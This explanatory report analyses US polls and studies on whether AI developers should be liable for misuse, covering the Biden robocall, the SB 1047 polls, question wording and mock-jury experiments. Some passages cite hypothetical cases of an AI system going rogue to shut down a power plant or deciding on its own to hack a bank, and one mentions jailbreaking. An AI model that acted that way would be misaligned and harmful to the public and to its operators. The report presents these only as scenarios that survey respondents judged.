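# What polls show about public support for holding AI developers liable for misuse

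## What does it mean to hold an AI developer liable for misuse, and who has polled the public about it?

Since 2023, pollsters have repeatedly asked Americans whether a company that builds an AI model should be legally responsible for harm that someone else does with it. A developer is the company or group that trains the model. Misuse is harm that a user causes on purpose, such as by committing fraud or getting help with a weapon, and liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or otherwise answer for it. Advocacy groups and business lobbies with a stake in the answer paid for most of the polls.

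In an early case, thousands of New Hampshire voters got a phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, urging them to save their vote for November. The calls went out on January 21, 2024, two days before the state's presidential primary. According to the *Forfeiture Order* (2024), a penalty decision by the Federal Communications Commission, the political consultant Steve Kramer wrote the script. An acquaintance turned it into audio for $150 with software from ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning start-up, and a calling company placed 9,581 calls. *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs ... to ban account* (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024) reports that the security firm Pindrop traced the voice by cutting the recording into 155 slices and comparing them with samples from more than 100 speech generators. ElevenLabs then suspended the user's account.

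The authorities pursued the caller, Kramer. The FCC fined him $6 million for faking the caller ID, an offence that does not depend on the content of the call. A jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate. Five months later a federal judge ordered him to pay $7,500 to each of three voters, and according to AP he refuses to pay either the voters or the fine. The League of Women Voters, which brought the civil suit with those voters, also sued companies that had transmitted the calls. None of these actions targeted ElevenLabs, which made the tool. The case raises the question of whether a toolmaker that has money but did not intend the harm should be liable when the caller who did intend it won't pay.

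### Negligence, strict liability and the user's crime

Under negligence, a company is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care, so a case against ElevenLabs would depend on its safeguards. Murphy and colleagues reported that customers needed a credit card to clone a voice, that the company allowed clones of politicians for obvious parody, and that five of its 40 staff handled moderation. A jury might find that adequate or careless. Under strict liability, the company would owe damages however careful it had been.

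According to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), American courts reserve strict liability mostly for a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and are slow to add others. Product liability, which is strict in some respects, might also apply if courts come to treat AI models as products. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan writes that negligence is for now the only kind of liability that clearly covers AI developers. Ramakrishnan would largely keep it that way, because developers earn nothing from much of the good that people do with their models, so making them pay for all the harm could lead them to withhold useful capabilities. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that most legal scholars who have taken a side want something stricter than negligence.

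ElevenLabs could also argue in its defence that Kramer committed the misuse. Lawyers call a third party's act an intervening or superseding cause when it breaks the link between the defendant's conduct and the harm. The modern tendency, according to van der Merwe and colleagues, is to excuse the defendant if the misuse was unforeseeable. That may be harder for AI companies to show, since several publicly acknowledge that people may misuse their models. But foreseeability is open to interpretation, and some courts have protected gun makers even from claims over misuse that anybody could foresee.

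Much of the newer legal writing treats the user's crime as a reason to divide the blame. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers a developer whose user "jailbreaks" a model, or tricks it past its safeguards. To escape liability, the developer would have to prove who the user was and that the jailbreak happened, and possibly also that its safeguards had been good enough. *Operational Agency* (2026) accepts that a malicious prompt can supersede the developer's fault, but would still allow shared liability if the developer had carelessly built a tool so easy to exploit. Deciding each party's share is harder. *Acting with AI* (2026) points out that foreseeing a general type of failure helps to show that a developer owed some duty of care, and leaves open how much of the fault belongs to each party. More than two parties may be involved, and Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in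 runaway AI* (2026) lists the model maker, the cloud provider, the business that customised the system and the user.

Negligence law deals mainly with bodily injury and damaged property, and van der Merwe and colleagues list election interference among the harms it handles poorly. A voter who sued ElevenLabs for negligence over the robocall might well have lost before anyone examined the company's safeguards. So a respondent who says ElevenLabs should be liable for the call is probably asking for new law, knowingly or not.

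Legislatures can pass new laws that expand or limit liability. A liability shield, for example, protects a company from claims, often on the condition that it meets stated requirements. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, calls this the carrot, with companies receiving immunity in exchange for audits and disclosure. The stick is the ordinary lawsuit, and the net is a compensation scheme that pays victims regardless of who was at fault.

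### What SB 1047 would have required

The best-known competing polls were about California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024 and the governor vetoed a month later. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would initially have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. It would also have covered anyone who spent more than $10 million and used a large amount of computing power to train such a model further.

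Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down, write a safety protocol, and publish a redacted copy of the protocol. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent that. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

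Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting largely on its own in ways that would be crimes if a person did them. The term covered other harms of comparable severity, but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

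Section 22606 of the final text of California's AI safety bill allows the state to sue over any violation, with injunctions and damages among the remedies. Only the large penalties on developers require actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The harm can be death, bodily injury, property damage or theft, as long as a violation of the bill caused it. Those penalties could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum would be $10 million, then $30 million. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) describes a stricter limit than the final text contains, reporting that late amendments let the attorney general act only once "critical" harm had happened or was imminent.

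The bill was much narrower than liability for every misuse. It held developers to a standard of reasonable care, as in negligence law. Only the attorney general could enforce the safety duties in court, and victims kept the claims they had under existing law. The Biden robocall would not have been covered. It caused nothing close to a critical harm, and a start-up that had just announced an $80 million funding round is unlikely to have spent more than $100 million training one voice model.

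The bill also changed while pollsters were asking about it. The spring version, analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), had no cost threshold and required developers to certify their safety findings under penalty of perjury. It also created a Frontier Model Division, which one July poll asked Californians about. By the end of August, the bill no longer included the division.

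### Who paid for the polls

A poll has a sponsor, who pays and usually has a say in the questions, and often a separate firm that finds the respondents and counts the answers. Headlines tend to carry whichever name sounds more neutral. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) puts the polling firm in the title, and explains below it that the group commissioned the survey and was itself a co-sponsor of the bill. (In California a bill's "co-sponsors" are the outside groups that back it from the start. The Judiciary Committee's analysis names the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.)

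The most frequent sponsor is the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which Daniel Colson founded in 2023 to press for government oversight of AI. AIPI's *American Voters Support Liability For Companies That Produce Political Deepfakes* (2024), a release about a poll on the robocall, describes a need for an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion" and presents AIPI as the one to fill it. Allies also publicise AIPI's polls. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on powerful AI, publicised the July survey in *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024).

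The California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that opposed SB 1047, hired the firm Bold Decision (2024) to run its own poll. Later sponsors included the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group concerned with marriage and children, and Demand Progress, a progressive group that campaigns against corporate power. Neither sells AI, but both want tighter limits on technology companies.

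A poll can be accurate even if its sponsor has an interest in the result, but its toplines, the published list of questions with the overall percentage for each answer, are worth reading before the press release.

### How to read one of these polls

Most of these surveys used online panels of volunteers who had signed up to answer questions. Volunteers differ from the public, so pollsters weight the sample to correct it. If people without degrees make up half of the state but a quarter of the sample, each of their answers counts double. AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), the July poll, weighted its Californians by education, gender, race, "survey engagement" and the 2020 election result. Its list of weights omits age, which is on the list for YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), the survey that Economic Security Project Action bought. Age may matter because a national poll on AI risk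 by the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) found that the oldest respondents were the most supportive of a pause in AI research. David Binder Research (2024), which polled Californians on the bill in May, instead chose likely voters by their voting history and reached them by phone, email and text.

Weighting makes a poll less precise, and AIPI's July poll allows a rough estimate of how much. For a simple random sample, the 95 percent margin of error is widest when opinion splits evenly, when it equals 0.98 divided by the square root of the number of respondents. With 1,000 respondents that is 3.1 points, but AIPI reported 5.2. By the same formula, a 5.2-point margin corresponds to a random sample of about 355 people (0.98/0.052, squared). If the wider margin reflects the weighting, as seems likely, AIPI's thousand interviews were only as precise as that smaller sample.

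Weighting reduces a poll's effective sample size because some answers count for much more than others. A standard approximation of that size is the number of interviews divided by one plus the squared standard deviation of the weights, when the weights average 1. YouGov's weights had a standard deviation of 0.37, so its 1,136 interviews were equivalent to about 1,000 equally weighted ones.

The same calculation works for the other 2024 polls that state a margin, including AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* (2024), a September survey that AIPI wrote with a critic of the bill.

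| Poll | Respondents | Stated margin (points) | Margin for a random sample of that size | Random sample that would give the stated margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, February | 1,103 | 4.6 | 3.0 | about 455 |
| David Binder Research, May | 800 | 3.5 | 3.5 | about 800 |
| AIPI, July | 1,000 | 5.2 | 3.1 | about 355 |
| Bold Decision, August | 1,005 | 3.09 | 3.09 | about 1,005 |
| AIPI, September | 1,018 | 3.5 | 3.1 | about 785 |

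Bold Decision's margin of error is the textbook figure for a random sample, which suggests that the firm left any weighting out of the calculation. AIPI's margins may be wider only because they include more of the real uncertainty, so the difference does not show that Bold Decision's poll was nearly three times as informative as AIPI's July poll.

Sampling error of this size can't overturn a 30-point lead, but it matters more for party breakdowns. A group that makes up a quarter of AIPI's July sample would have a margin of error of roughly 10 points. The margin of error also doesn't account for question wording. Rethink Priorities repeated a YouGov question about pausing AI research, but toned down the description of the pause's supporters and added a line on the opposing view. It estimated support at 51 percent, compared with YouGov's 58 to 61 percent. A question worded to lead people towards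 one answer is called a push question, but this comparison suggests that milder differences in wording may also change the result.

Few people come to these polls with a view already formed. Rethink Priorities estimated that 72 percent of American adults worried little or not at all about AI in daily life, and warned that polls on such an unfamiliar subject may collect "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up on the spot. A "not sure" option prevents some of these. In AIPI's July poll, between 18 and 38 percent of respondents chose it on the questions where the toplines list it, and the share was highest on whether legislators should vote for SB 1047. AIPI also asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough. The toplines list no "not sure" option for that question, and the three answers add up to 99 percent.

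## What do people say when asked directly whether developers should answer for misuse?

Most people say yes. When pollsters describe a serious harm, roughly 60 to 90 percent of respondents want the AI company to be liable, and in polls that report opposition, 20 percent or less are against it. But some of the best-known questions don't mention a wrongdoer, so they are weaker evidence about misuse than their headlines suggest.

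### AIPI's questions in 2023 and 2024

YouGov surveyed 1,118 voters for AIPI in early September 2023. According to AIPI's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* (2023), 73 percent said AI companies should be liable for "harms from technology they create", and 11 percent said they should not. That phrase covers misuse, such as a fraudster cloning a voice, but also harm without misuse, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice, and voters could have said yes with only the second kind in mind. The phrase also leaves out whether the company took reasonable care. Some of the 73 percent may want strict liability, while others may assume that a company behind a harmful product must have been careless.

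On February 12, 2024, three weeks after the Biden robocall, AIPI asked 1,103 voters questions that dealt more directly with misuse. The table compares four items from that poll with the September one. Net support is the percentage in favour minus the percentage against.

| Who or what would be liable | In favour (%) | Against (%) | Neither (%) | Net support (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies, for harms from technology they create (September 2023) | 73 | 11 | 16 | 62 |
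| Companies that create models used to generate fake political content | 84 | 4 | 12 | 80 |
| AI companies, under a new law, if people use their models for political deepfakes | 70 | 13 | 17 | 57 |
| ElevenLabs, for the New Hampshire robocall | 66 | 14 | 20 | 52 |
| The maker of a model that someone used to help create a virus | 67 | 13 | 20 | 54 |

Seventy-five percent also supported holding developers liable when people use AI-generated content for scams and deceptive political tactics. Majorities of Republicans (71 percent), Democrats (74 percent) and independents (63 percent) supported the proposed law.

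Support was highest for the most general statement about political fakes and 18 points lower for ElevenLabs, the only real company on the list. Perhaps some voters who accept the principle hesitate to apply it to a particular firm. They may not have heard of ElevenLabs, or may have thought of Kramer, the consultant who ordered the call. The general statement could also bring to mind a company whose whole business is political fakery, which is easier to blame than a maker of general voice software.

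But the release gives two conflicting figures for support for holding ElevenLabs liable, "more than 80%" in its opening paragraph and 66 percent in its list of results. AIPI may have asked about ElevenLabs twice, or whoever wrote the opening may have mistakenly used the figure for political fakes in general. The 66 percent figure seems more reliable because the release also gives the corresponding figure for opposition. If the higher figure is right, though, naming a real company made little or no difference to support.

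The virus item has a similar problem, and it matters more. In the release's second paragraph, the 13 percent are people who said "just the individual" should be liable, but in the list they are people who said the company should not be. If AIPI offered voters the choice of blaming only the person who made the virus, then 67 percent considered and rejected that option, which would be good evidence about misuse. If AIPI asked only about the company, many voters may never have thought about the culprit. Only the exact wording of the question could show which of these AIPI asked.

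AIPI also told these voters about a study in which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tested whether its models increase the risk of bioterrorism, and 62 percent said the results made them more concerned. If the virus question came afterwards, respondents had just been thinking about AI and bioweapons when they answered it.

### Polls by other sponsors

Groups with different politics have since found majorities for liability too, though smaller ones than AIPI's highest figures. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) gave respondents a choice between two statements. The first was that people who suffer from "misleading, illegal, or otherwise faulty recommendations" by an AI system should be able to hold its developers "and/or deployers" (businesses that offer the system to users) liable for damages. The second was that Congress should shield AI companies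 from liability for harm they did not intend, such as when an AI service helps somebody make a chemical or biological weapon. Among 1,700 registered voters, 62 percent chose liability, 20 percent chose the shield and 18 percent were unsure.

The wording favored liability. Only the argument for the shield mentions the weapon, which makes the shield sound reckless. A fairer version would have given the shield's supporters their own best reason, such as keeping useful products on the market. The toplines also list this question after one on whether AI could soon be used dangerously, which mentions the same kinds of weapons. And the liability statement isn't really about misuse, since it describes a person harmed by bad advice rather than by a criminal. The 62 percent result therefore shows that voters reject a shield when it is presented alongside a chemical weapon, but not how many would hold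 a developer liable for a poisoner's actions.

The Institute for Family Studies gave its respondents concrete cases. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, in a national sample and in extra samples from six mostly Republican states. These are the national shares who would hold the company liable:

| What the AI system did | Would hold the company liable (%) |
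|---|---|
| Gave instructions to a terrorist | 70 |
| Convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide | 70 |
| Went rogue and shut down a power plant | 69 |
| Caused a major error in a legal case | 58 |
| Gave a student incorrect study help | 43 |

Only the terrorist case is plainly misuse. In the power plant case, the system acts by itself, so there is no human criminal to blame. If people were more lenient toward the company when a user was guilty, the terrorist case should have drawn less support than the power plant case, but it didn't. The comparison is rough, because people may see a terrorist attack as worse than a blackout, which could hide some leniency. Still, support seems to depend more on the severity of the harm than on whether somebody else intended it. The terrorist figure is also close to AIPI's 67 percent for the virus two years earlier, despite the different sponsor and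 wording.

"Liable" only loosely describes what these respondents supported, which the caption on Toscano and Stone's chart of the five cases calls "major financial fines or penalties". A fine goes to the government, and a victim who wants compensation usually has to sue. A voter could want the state to punish a company that helped a terrorist without wanting thousands of private lawsuits, or the reverse. The institute asked about lawsuits in an earlier poll and found nine-to-one support for letting families sue AI companies whose products harmed a child. Support might be lower for lawsuits over harm to adults, who tend to get less sympathy than children.

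Liability for harm to children may even affect how some people vote. Toscano and Stone asked each respondent about one candidate with a randomly chosen party and a randomly chosen position on AI. Nationally, both Trump voters and Harris voters leaned towards candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. No candidate in the experiment proposed making companies liable for terrorism or fraud.

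### Does the developer take blame away from the user?

Asking only about the company doesn't show whether people would also hold the user liable. In January 2024, after fake pornographic images of Taylor Swift had spread online, AIPI asked 975 voters about both. AIPI's *84% of Americans Supporting Making Non-Consensual AI-Generated Porn Illegal* (2024) reports that 91 percent would hold the individual user liable and 87 percent would hold the company liable. If everyone answered both questions, at least 78 percent would hold both liable, since at most 9 percent left out the user and at most 13 percent left out the company. However, the release describes the companies as "creating AI models for deepfake porn", which fits a specialist in such images better than the maker of a general image generator.

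The psychologists Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, recruited British and American participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants read about an AI system that hacked into a bank, then scored each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They scored each party separately, so a higher score for one did not require a lower score for another.

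In the misuse story, a malicious user named Henry Brown tells the system to make money by breaking into accounts at the bank. About 55 people read a version that never mentions the developer. Another 81 read a version in which the developer had learned from its own tests that the system could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to outpace competitors. In a second story, Brown asks only for money, and the system decides on the hack by itself. In the version of that story that mentions the developer, the developer has skipped proper security tests, and Brown has left the system unsupervised to go grocery shopping.

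| Story and measure | User's score, developer not mentioned | User's score, developer mentioned | Developer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack: cause | 82.0 | 85.7 | 77.9 |
| User orders the hack: blame | 86.8 | 87.5 | 77.8 |
| User asks only for money: cause | 50.9 | 38.1 | 81.8 |
| User asks only for money: blame | 49.7 | 36.4 | 82.2 |

When Brown ordered the crime, the developer's presence did not lower his scores for cause and blame, and participants blamed the developer heavily as well. They also rated the developer as better able than Brown to foresee the hack (80.8 against 71.3), so a developer who called the crime unforeseeable would probably not have persuaded them. Carro and Lagnado write in their summary that the developer's presence reduced the causal role people gave to the user, but that was true only of the innocent request.

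The drop for the innocent user is not very secure, because it comes from comparing two separate experiments whose participants differed by almost nine years in average age, and it only just reached statistical significance. A more serious limit is that neither story had a careful developer. A company that finds a danger in testing and ignores it would probably look careless to a jury, so the results fit a belief in negligence just as well as one in strict liability. A version where the developer had tested thoroughly, added safeguards and still failed to stop Brown would have helped distinguish the two.

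When respondents score each party separately, they can also easily blame everyone. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, instead had 815 Americans rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most to least responsible. Respondents held the user slightly more responsible, with an average rank of about 1.8, against 2.0 for the developer or deployer and 2.2 for the system. But most of the scenarios were about mistakes, such as a student copying a wrong answer into maths homework. Only one, a misinformation campaign, clearly involved a user who set out to do serious harm, and the averages combine it with the rest.

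In the same experiment, Hou and colleagues had 97 of the participants read articles on catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards these readers were much more negative about AI's effect on society, but they ranked users and developers about as before. If that holds more widely, a frightening preamble like AIPI's may change how people feel about AI more than whom they hold responsible for its harms.

### What happens when people have to divide the fault

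Juries often have to divide fault into percentages that add up to 100, so any fault they assign to the developer reduces someone else's share. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained 199 American graduates in a simplified version of negligence law and then gave them this task.

One of their four cases resembles the robocall. A fan uses one generative AI tool and several older voice-cloning programs to make fake recordings of a TikTok influencer crying that she has been kidnapped, then shares them on a forum. A scammer plays one of them to the influencer's husband, who pays $100,000. The police never find the scammer and can't tell which recording was used. The mock jurors divided the fault among the family, the fan and the AI company. In 44 of one group's 52 verdicts, they assigned no fault to the company.

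Pollsters avoid this difficulty by telling respondents that the company's model was used. In a lawsuit over the real robocall, a lawyer for ElevenLabs would have made Pindrop's tracing of the voice one of the first targets. If the tracing had failed, some of the voters who told AIPI that the company should be liable might well have changed their minds as jurors.

People who blame "the AI" do not always mean its developer. Nguyen and colleagues at first let participants assign fault to the AI system itself, and 36 percent did so in at least one case. The researchers then explained that software can't bear legal fault and asked participants to divide the fault again. Three participants had started with identical answers about a leaked book manuscript: 10 percent for the victim, 40 for the company, 35 for the user and 15 for the AI. One moved all 15 points to the company. Another raised the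 other three shares roughly in proportion. The third cut the company's share to 30 percent and raised the user's to 45 and the victim's to 25.

In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share of the blame moved to the user, the victim or both. Much of this shift was proportional rescaling, but in 26 verdicts the user or victim gained more blame than rescaling would explain. All four cases involved accidents by the user, and an obvious criminal might receive even more of the blame.

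The size of the developer's share can matter a great deal, and a yes-or-no poll can't measure it. Suppose a jury finds the company 20 percent at fault for a $100,000 loss and the user 80 percent, and the user has no money. Under proportionate liability, where each defendant pays only for its own share, the victim gets $20,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $100,000 from the company. If the three New Hampshire voters had won a case against both Kramer and ElevenLabs, the choice between these rules would have decided whether the company had to cover Kramer's unpaid share. A voter who says that ElevenLabs should be liable could have either rule in mind. Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Lima and others, in which people held both users and developers responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more. So at least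 some people may be considering who can afford to pay as well as who did wrong.

### Why social media companies got a different answer

Most people say AI developers should be liable for misuse, whereas Pew Research Center found in 2021 that 56 percent of Americans opposed letting people sue social media companies over what users post. The two situations look much the same, because in both a company supplies the tool and a user does the harm.

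One possible reason is that people dislike lawsuits more than "liability", a word that doesn't bring a courtroom to mind. That can't be the whole explanation, because Demand Progress found majority support even though its question mentioned damages, and the Institute for Family Studies found overwhelming support for a family's right to sue.

The seriousness of the harm probably explains more of the difference. Pew asked about users' posts in general, and most posts hurt nobody. The polls on AI were about viruses, terrorists and stolen elections. In the institute's own survey, 70 percent supported penalties for helping a terrorist, but only 43 percent did for botching a student's homework. A majority might support suing Facebook over a post that helped a terrorist, while fewer than half might support suing OpenAI over anything a user does with ChatGPT's text.

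People may also see a difference between displaying somebody's words and producing them. A social network displays what its user wrote, whereas ElevenLabs' software generated the voice in the robocall. The mock jurors did respond to what the product had done. In the two cases where Nguyen and colleagues had the AI product help cause the harm, 37 to 40 percent of verdicts gave the AI system some fault, compared with 10 to 16 percent in the two cases where it played no part.

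Pew also asked its question before ChatGPT existed and, unlike most sponsors of the AI polls, doesn't campaign for or against liability. Sponsorship alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap, since Toscano and Stone tried to word their questions neutrally and several respondents complained that the survey favoured the AI industry. But comparing polls that differ in so many ways can't separate all these explanations. A better test would describe a single harm, such as a fake video that gets a teacher fired, and ask a random half of the respondents about suing the site that hosted the video and the other half about suing the company whose model made it.

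## What did the polls on SB 1047 find, and why did they disagree?

Estimates of support for SB 1047 ranged from 28 to 78 percent in 2024, and question wording probably explains most of the difference. In May, David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) found 77 percent of likely voters in favour. In August, Rosenblatt's memo *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024) reported 28 percent support in a Bold Decision poll that the California Chamber of Commerce publicised.

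AIPI polled Californians about the bill four times, the last time with one of its critics. The American Prospect, a progressive magazine, reported 70 percent support in AIPI's late-August poll but gave no figure for opposition, and David Binder Research's memo gives none either. For these two polls, the table shows the lowest possible net support. With 77 percent in favour, for example, at most 23 percent can have been against, so net support was at least 54 points.

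| Poll and sponsor | Dates in 2024 | Sample | What respondents heard first | For (%) | Against (%) | Net support (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | May 18–22 | 800 likely California voters | Possible catastrophes, no opposing case | 77 | Not given | At least 54 |
| AIPI | July 9 | 1,000 California voters | Both cases, opponents last | 59 | 20 | 39 |
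| AI Policy Institute | August 4–5 | 1,000 California voters | Wording not in the release | 65 | 25 | 40 |
| Bold Decision, for the California Chamber of Commerce | August 9–12 | 1,005 likely California voters | Fines, bureaucrats and lost jobs, no supporting case | 28 | 46 | −18 |
| AIPI, as reported by The American Prospect | Late August | Californians | Same opening sentence as in July | 70 | Not given | At least 40 |
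| YouGov, for Economic Security Project Action | September 11–13 | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | Nearly the same text as in May | 78 | 12 | 66 |
| AIPI, with the critic Dean Ball | September 13–14 | 1,018 likely California voters | Both cases, supporters last | 62 | 25 | 37 |

Among the California polls that report both support and opposition, net support runs from minus 18 to plus 40. AIPI finished the poll at one extreme on August 5, and Bold Decision started the other on August 9. Sampling error can't produce a 58-point swing, and news about an obscure state bill probably couldn't either.

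### What each pollster told respondents

David Binder Research described a proposal that would require companies to test their most powerful AI systems before releasing them. If a test showed that a system could cause a catastrophe, such as shutting down the power grid or "creating biological weapons", the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards". The attorney general could hold the company accountable if it failed to do so. This summarises the bill's main duties fairly, but respondents heard nothing about costs, penalties or opponents' arguments. Few people will object to reasonable safeguards against biological weapons, and 55 percent of respondents strongly supported the proposal.

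Bold Decision did not tell its respondents about any of these dangers. According to Rosenblatt, they read that the bill would create a state agency and could make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars for not carrying out "orders from state bureaucrats". They also read that such rules might drive companies, investment and jobs out of California. The question did not include the word "safety". In the question listed just before it, respondents read that AI could bring the state $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years, and were then asked how important it was for California to lead the industry. Eighty percent called it very or somewhat important.

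AIPI's July poll gave respondents arguments for and against the bill. The full question, which appears in the poll's crosstabs (tables of answers by group), described a bill that would require safety tests and make developers liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they "did not take appropriate precautions" (AIPI, 2024). Supporters were described as warning of cyberattacks and biological weapons. Opponents were said to warn of red tape, companies leaving the state and harm to small and open-source developers, and to accuse supporters of fear-mongering. The opponents' arguments came last, and the bill still led by 39 points.

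AIPI's respondents therefore heard a version of the Chamber's argument about companies leaving, and most still supported the bill. That suggests Bold Decision got its result largely because its question gave no reason to support the bill, although the startup fines and jobs forecast in that question also went further than anything in AIPI's.

YouGov's September poll also suggests that wording helps explain why the polls disagreed. It used almost exactly the May text, with a new introduction about the bill's possible national effects. It found 78 percent support, against 77 percent in May, even though it polled the whole country four months later through an online panel. Californians who heard different wording gave very different answers.

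Republicans seem to have been the most sensitive to the opposing case. Their support fell 29 points, from 73 percent in May, when respondents weren't given that case, to 44 percent in AIPI's July poll. Support among Democrats fell 11 points, from 82 to 71 percent. Party subgroups are small, so the exact sizes of these drops are unreliable.

All these comparisons are weakened by their reliance on separate polls rather than random halves of one sample. The firms also differed in how they found respondents and in the answers they offered. Bold Decision included a middle option, "neutral", which 26 percent chose, whereas AIPI offered "not sure". A voter who understands the bill but doesn't much care about it might choose the first but not the second. The 49-point gap between the May and August results is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of Californians whom a change of wording could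 sway, though even half of that would be a very large effect.

### The dispute over the Chamber's question

The Chamber's poll appeared in Politico's California newsletter just before the legislature's final votes, but the Chamber did not at first publish the full results. When The American Prospect obtained and printed the question, the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, called it manipulative and said it described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill called it a push question and was surprised that only 46 percent of respondents opposed the bill. Teri Olle of Economic Security California, one of the bill's co-sponsors, also noted that even with such leading questions, a majority had not opposed the bill.

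Olle's point is weaker than it sounds, because a quarter of respondents chose the neutral option. Of those who chose a side, 62 percent were against.

Denise Davis, replying to the magazine for the Chamber, said the question came directly from language in the bill and highlighted its financial penalties. She was partly right, because the bill still included a new state division when Bold Decision was interviewing, and repeat violations could bring penalties in the tens of millions of dollars.

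But a company that can spend $100 million training one model is not a small startup in any ordinary sense. The Chamber's question also gave the impression that disobeying an official was enough to trigger the fines, when the large penalties depended on harm or an imminent threat of it.

"Push question" is therefore a reasonable description, though a poll of 1,005 people is not strictly a push poll, which is a campaign message disguised as a survey and sent to as many voters as possible. The sponsors' question in May and September was also leading, since it gave only one side, but its information, unlike the other question's, was broadly true.

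### The poll that a supporter and a critic wrote together

In September, while the bill awaited the governor's decision, AIPI's Daniel Colson wrote a new poll with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post sympathetic to the bill, presents the poll as the supporters' answer to the Chamber and calls it an adversarial collaboration, a study that people on opposite sides of a dispute design together.

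Respondents read that the bill would require safety protocols, audits and certified compliance, create a state board and let the attorney general bring civil actions. The argument against it, which Ball's side actually made, was that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI, which opponents consider essential for competition and even for safety research. The argument for it was again about the risk of cyberattacks and biological weapons. AIPI reports that 62 percent supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it, with majorities among Democrats (68 percent), independents (58) and Republicans (53).

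This poll is the best evidence on the bill because a critic had a say in the wording, respondents heard arguments for and against the bill, and the legislature had already settled the text. Net support was 37 points, close to the 39 and 40 that AIPI had found with questions it wrote without Ball, which suggests that AIPI's own wording had not greatly inflated support.

It still did not mention that the bill covered only models costing more than $100 million, how large the penalties could be, or that developers had to take reasonable care rather than guarantee safety. It also left out the arguments the Chamber had relied on, about jobs and companies leaving the state. The supporters' argument came last this time, so respondents answered just after hearing about biological weapons.

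Later questions in the same poll suggest that the lead was fragile. After a longer set of arguments, 54 percent agreed more with the supporters and 28 percent with the opponents. After a list of prominent people and groups on each side, the split was 48 to 33. The supporters' lead fell from 37 points to 26 and then 15. The same respondents answered every question, so differences between samples cannot explain the drop. However, the questions were not identical, and a person can support a bill and still find its opponents' arguments better.

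The list of names may have changed people's answers mainly through party loyalty. It named Elon Musk as a supporter and Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic former House speaker, as a critic. Between the second and third questions, agreement with the supporters fell from 61 to 50 percent among Democrats and rose from 46 to 47 percent among Republicans. The parties were close on the third question partly because Democrats' agreement had fallen, though AIPI describes support as strong across party lines.

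Polls by groups outside the dispute over the bill also found support, but in less detail. USC Today, the University of Southern California's news site, listed the bill among the proposals that voters supported in a poll taken after it had passed. According to Economic Security Project Action, 75 percent of Latino voters supported the bill in a poll by the Latino Community Foundation. The Latino Community Foundation (2024) interviewed 902 Californians online and by telephone, in English or Spanish, and two charitable foundations paid for the poll. In AIPI's July poll, which presented the cases for and against the bill, 60 percent of Latino respondents supported it.

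### Support for the liability provision

A person can support SB 1047 for its safety tests and have no view on liability, so the overall results are only indirect evidence of support for liability. AIPI's July poll is more useful because it also covered eight parts of the bill separately. On holding developers of large models "liable for catastrophic harms caused by their models", 70 percent were in favour, 9 percent were against and 20 percent were not sure.

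That is a net 61 points, 22 more than the same respondents gave the whole bill. Only the question on the bill included the opposing arguments, which could explain the gap, but that question comes first in the toplines. If AIPI asked the questions in that order, respondents had already heard those arguments when they reached liability, and many who doubted the bill as a whole still liked this part of it. This is clearest among Republicans, of whom 44 percent supported the bill and 63 percent supported liability, while opposition fell from 33 percent on the bill to 12 percent on liability.

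People also weren't simply agreeing with everything on the list. Liability ranked fourth of the eight parts, a few points behind general safety measures (74 percent), cybersecurity and testing rules (73) and an emergency shutdown (73). It was well ahead of a public computing platform (54) and the new state division (53).
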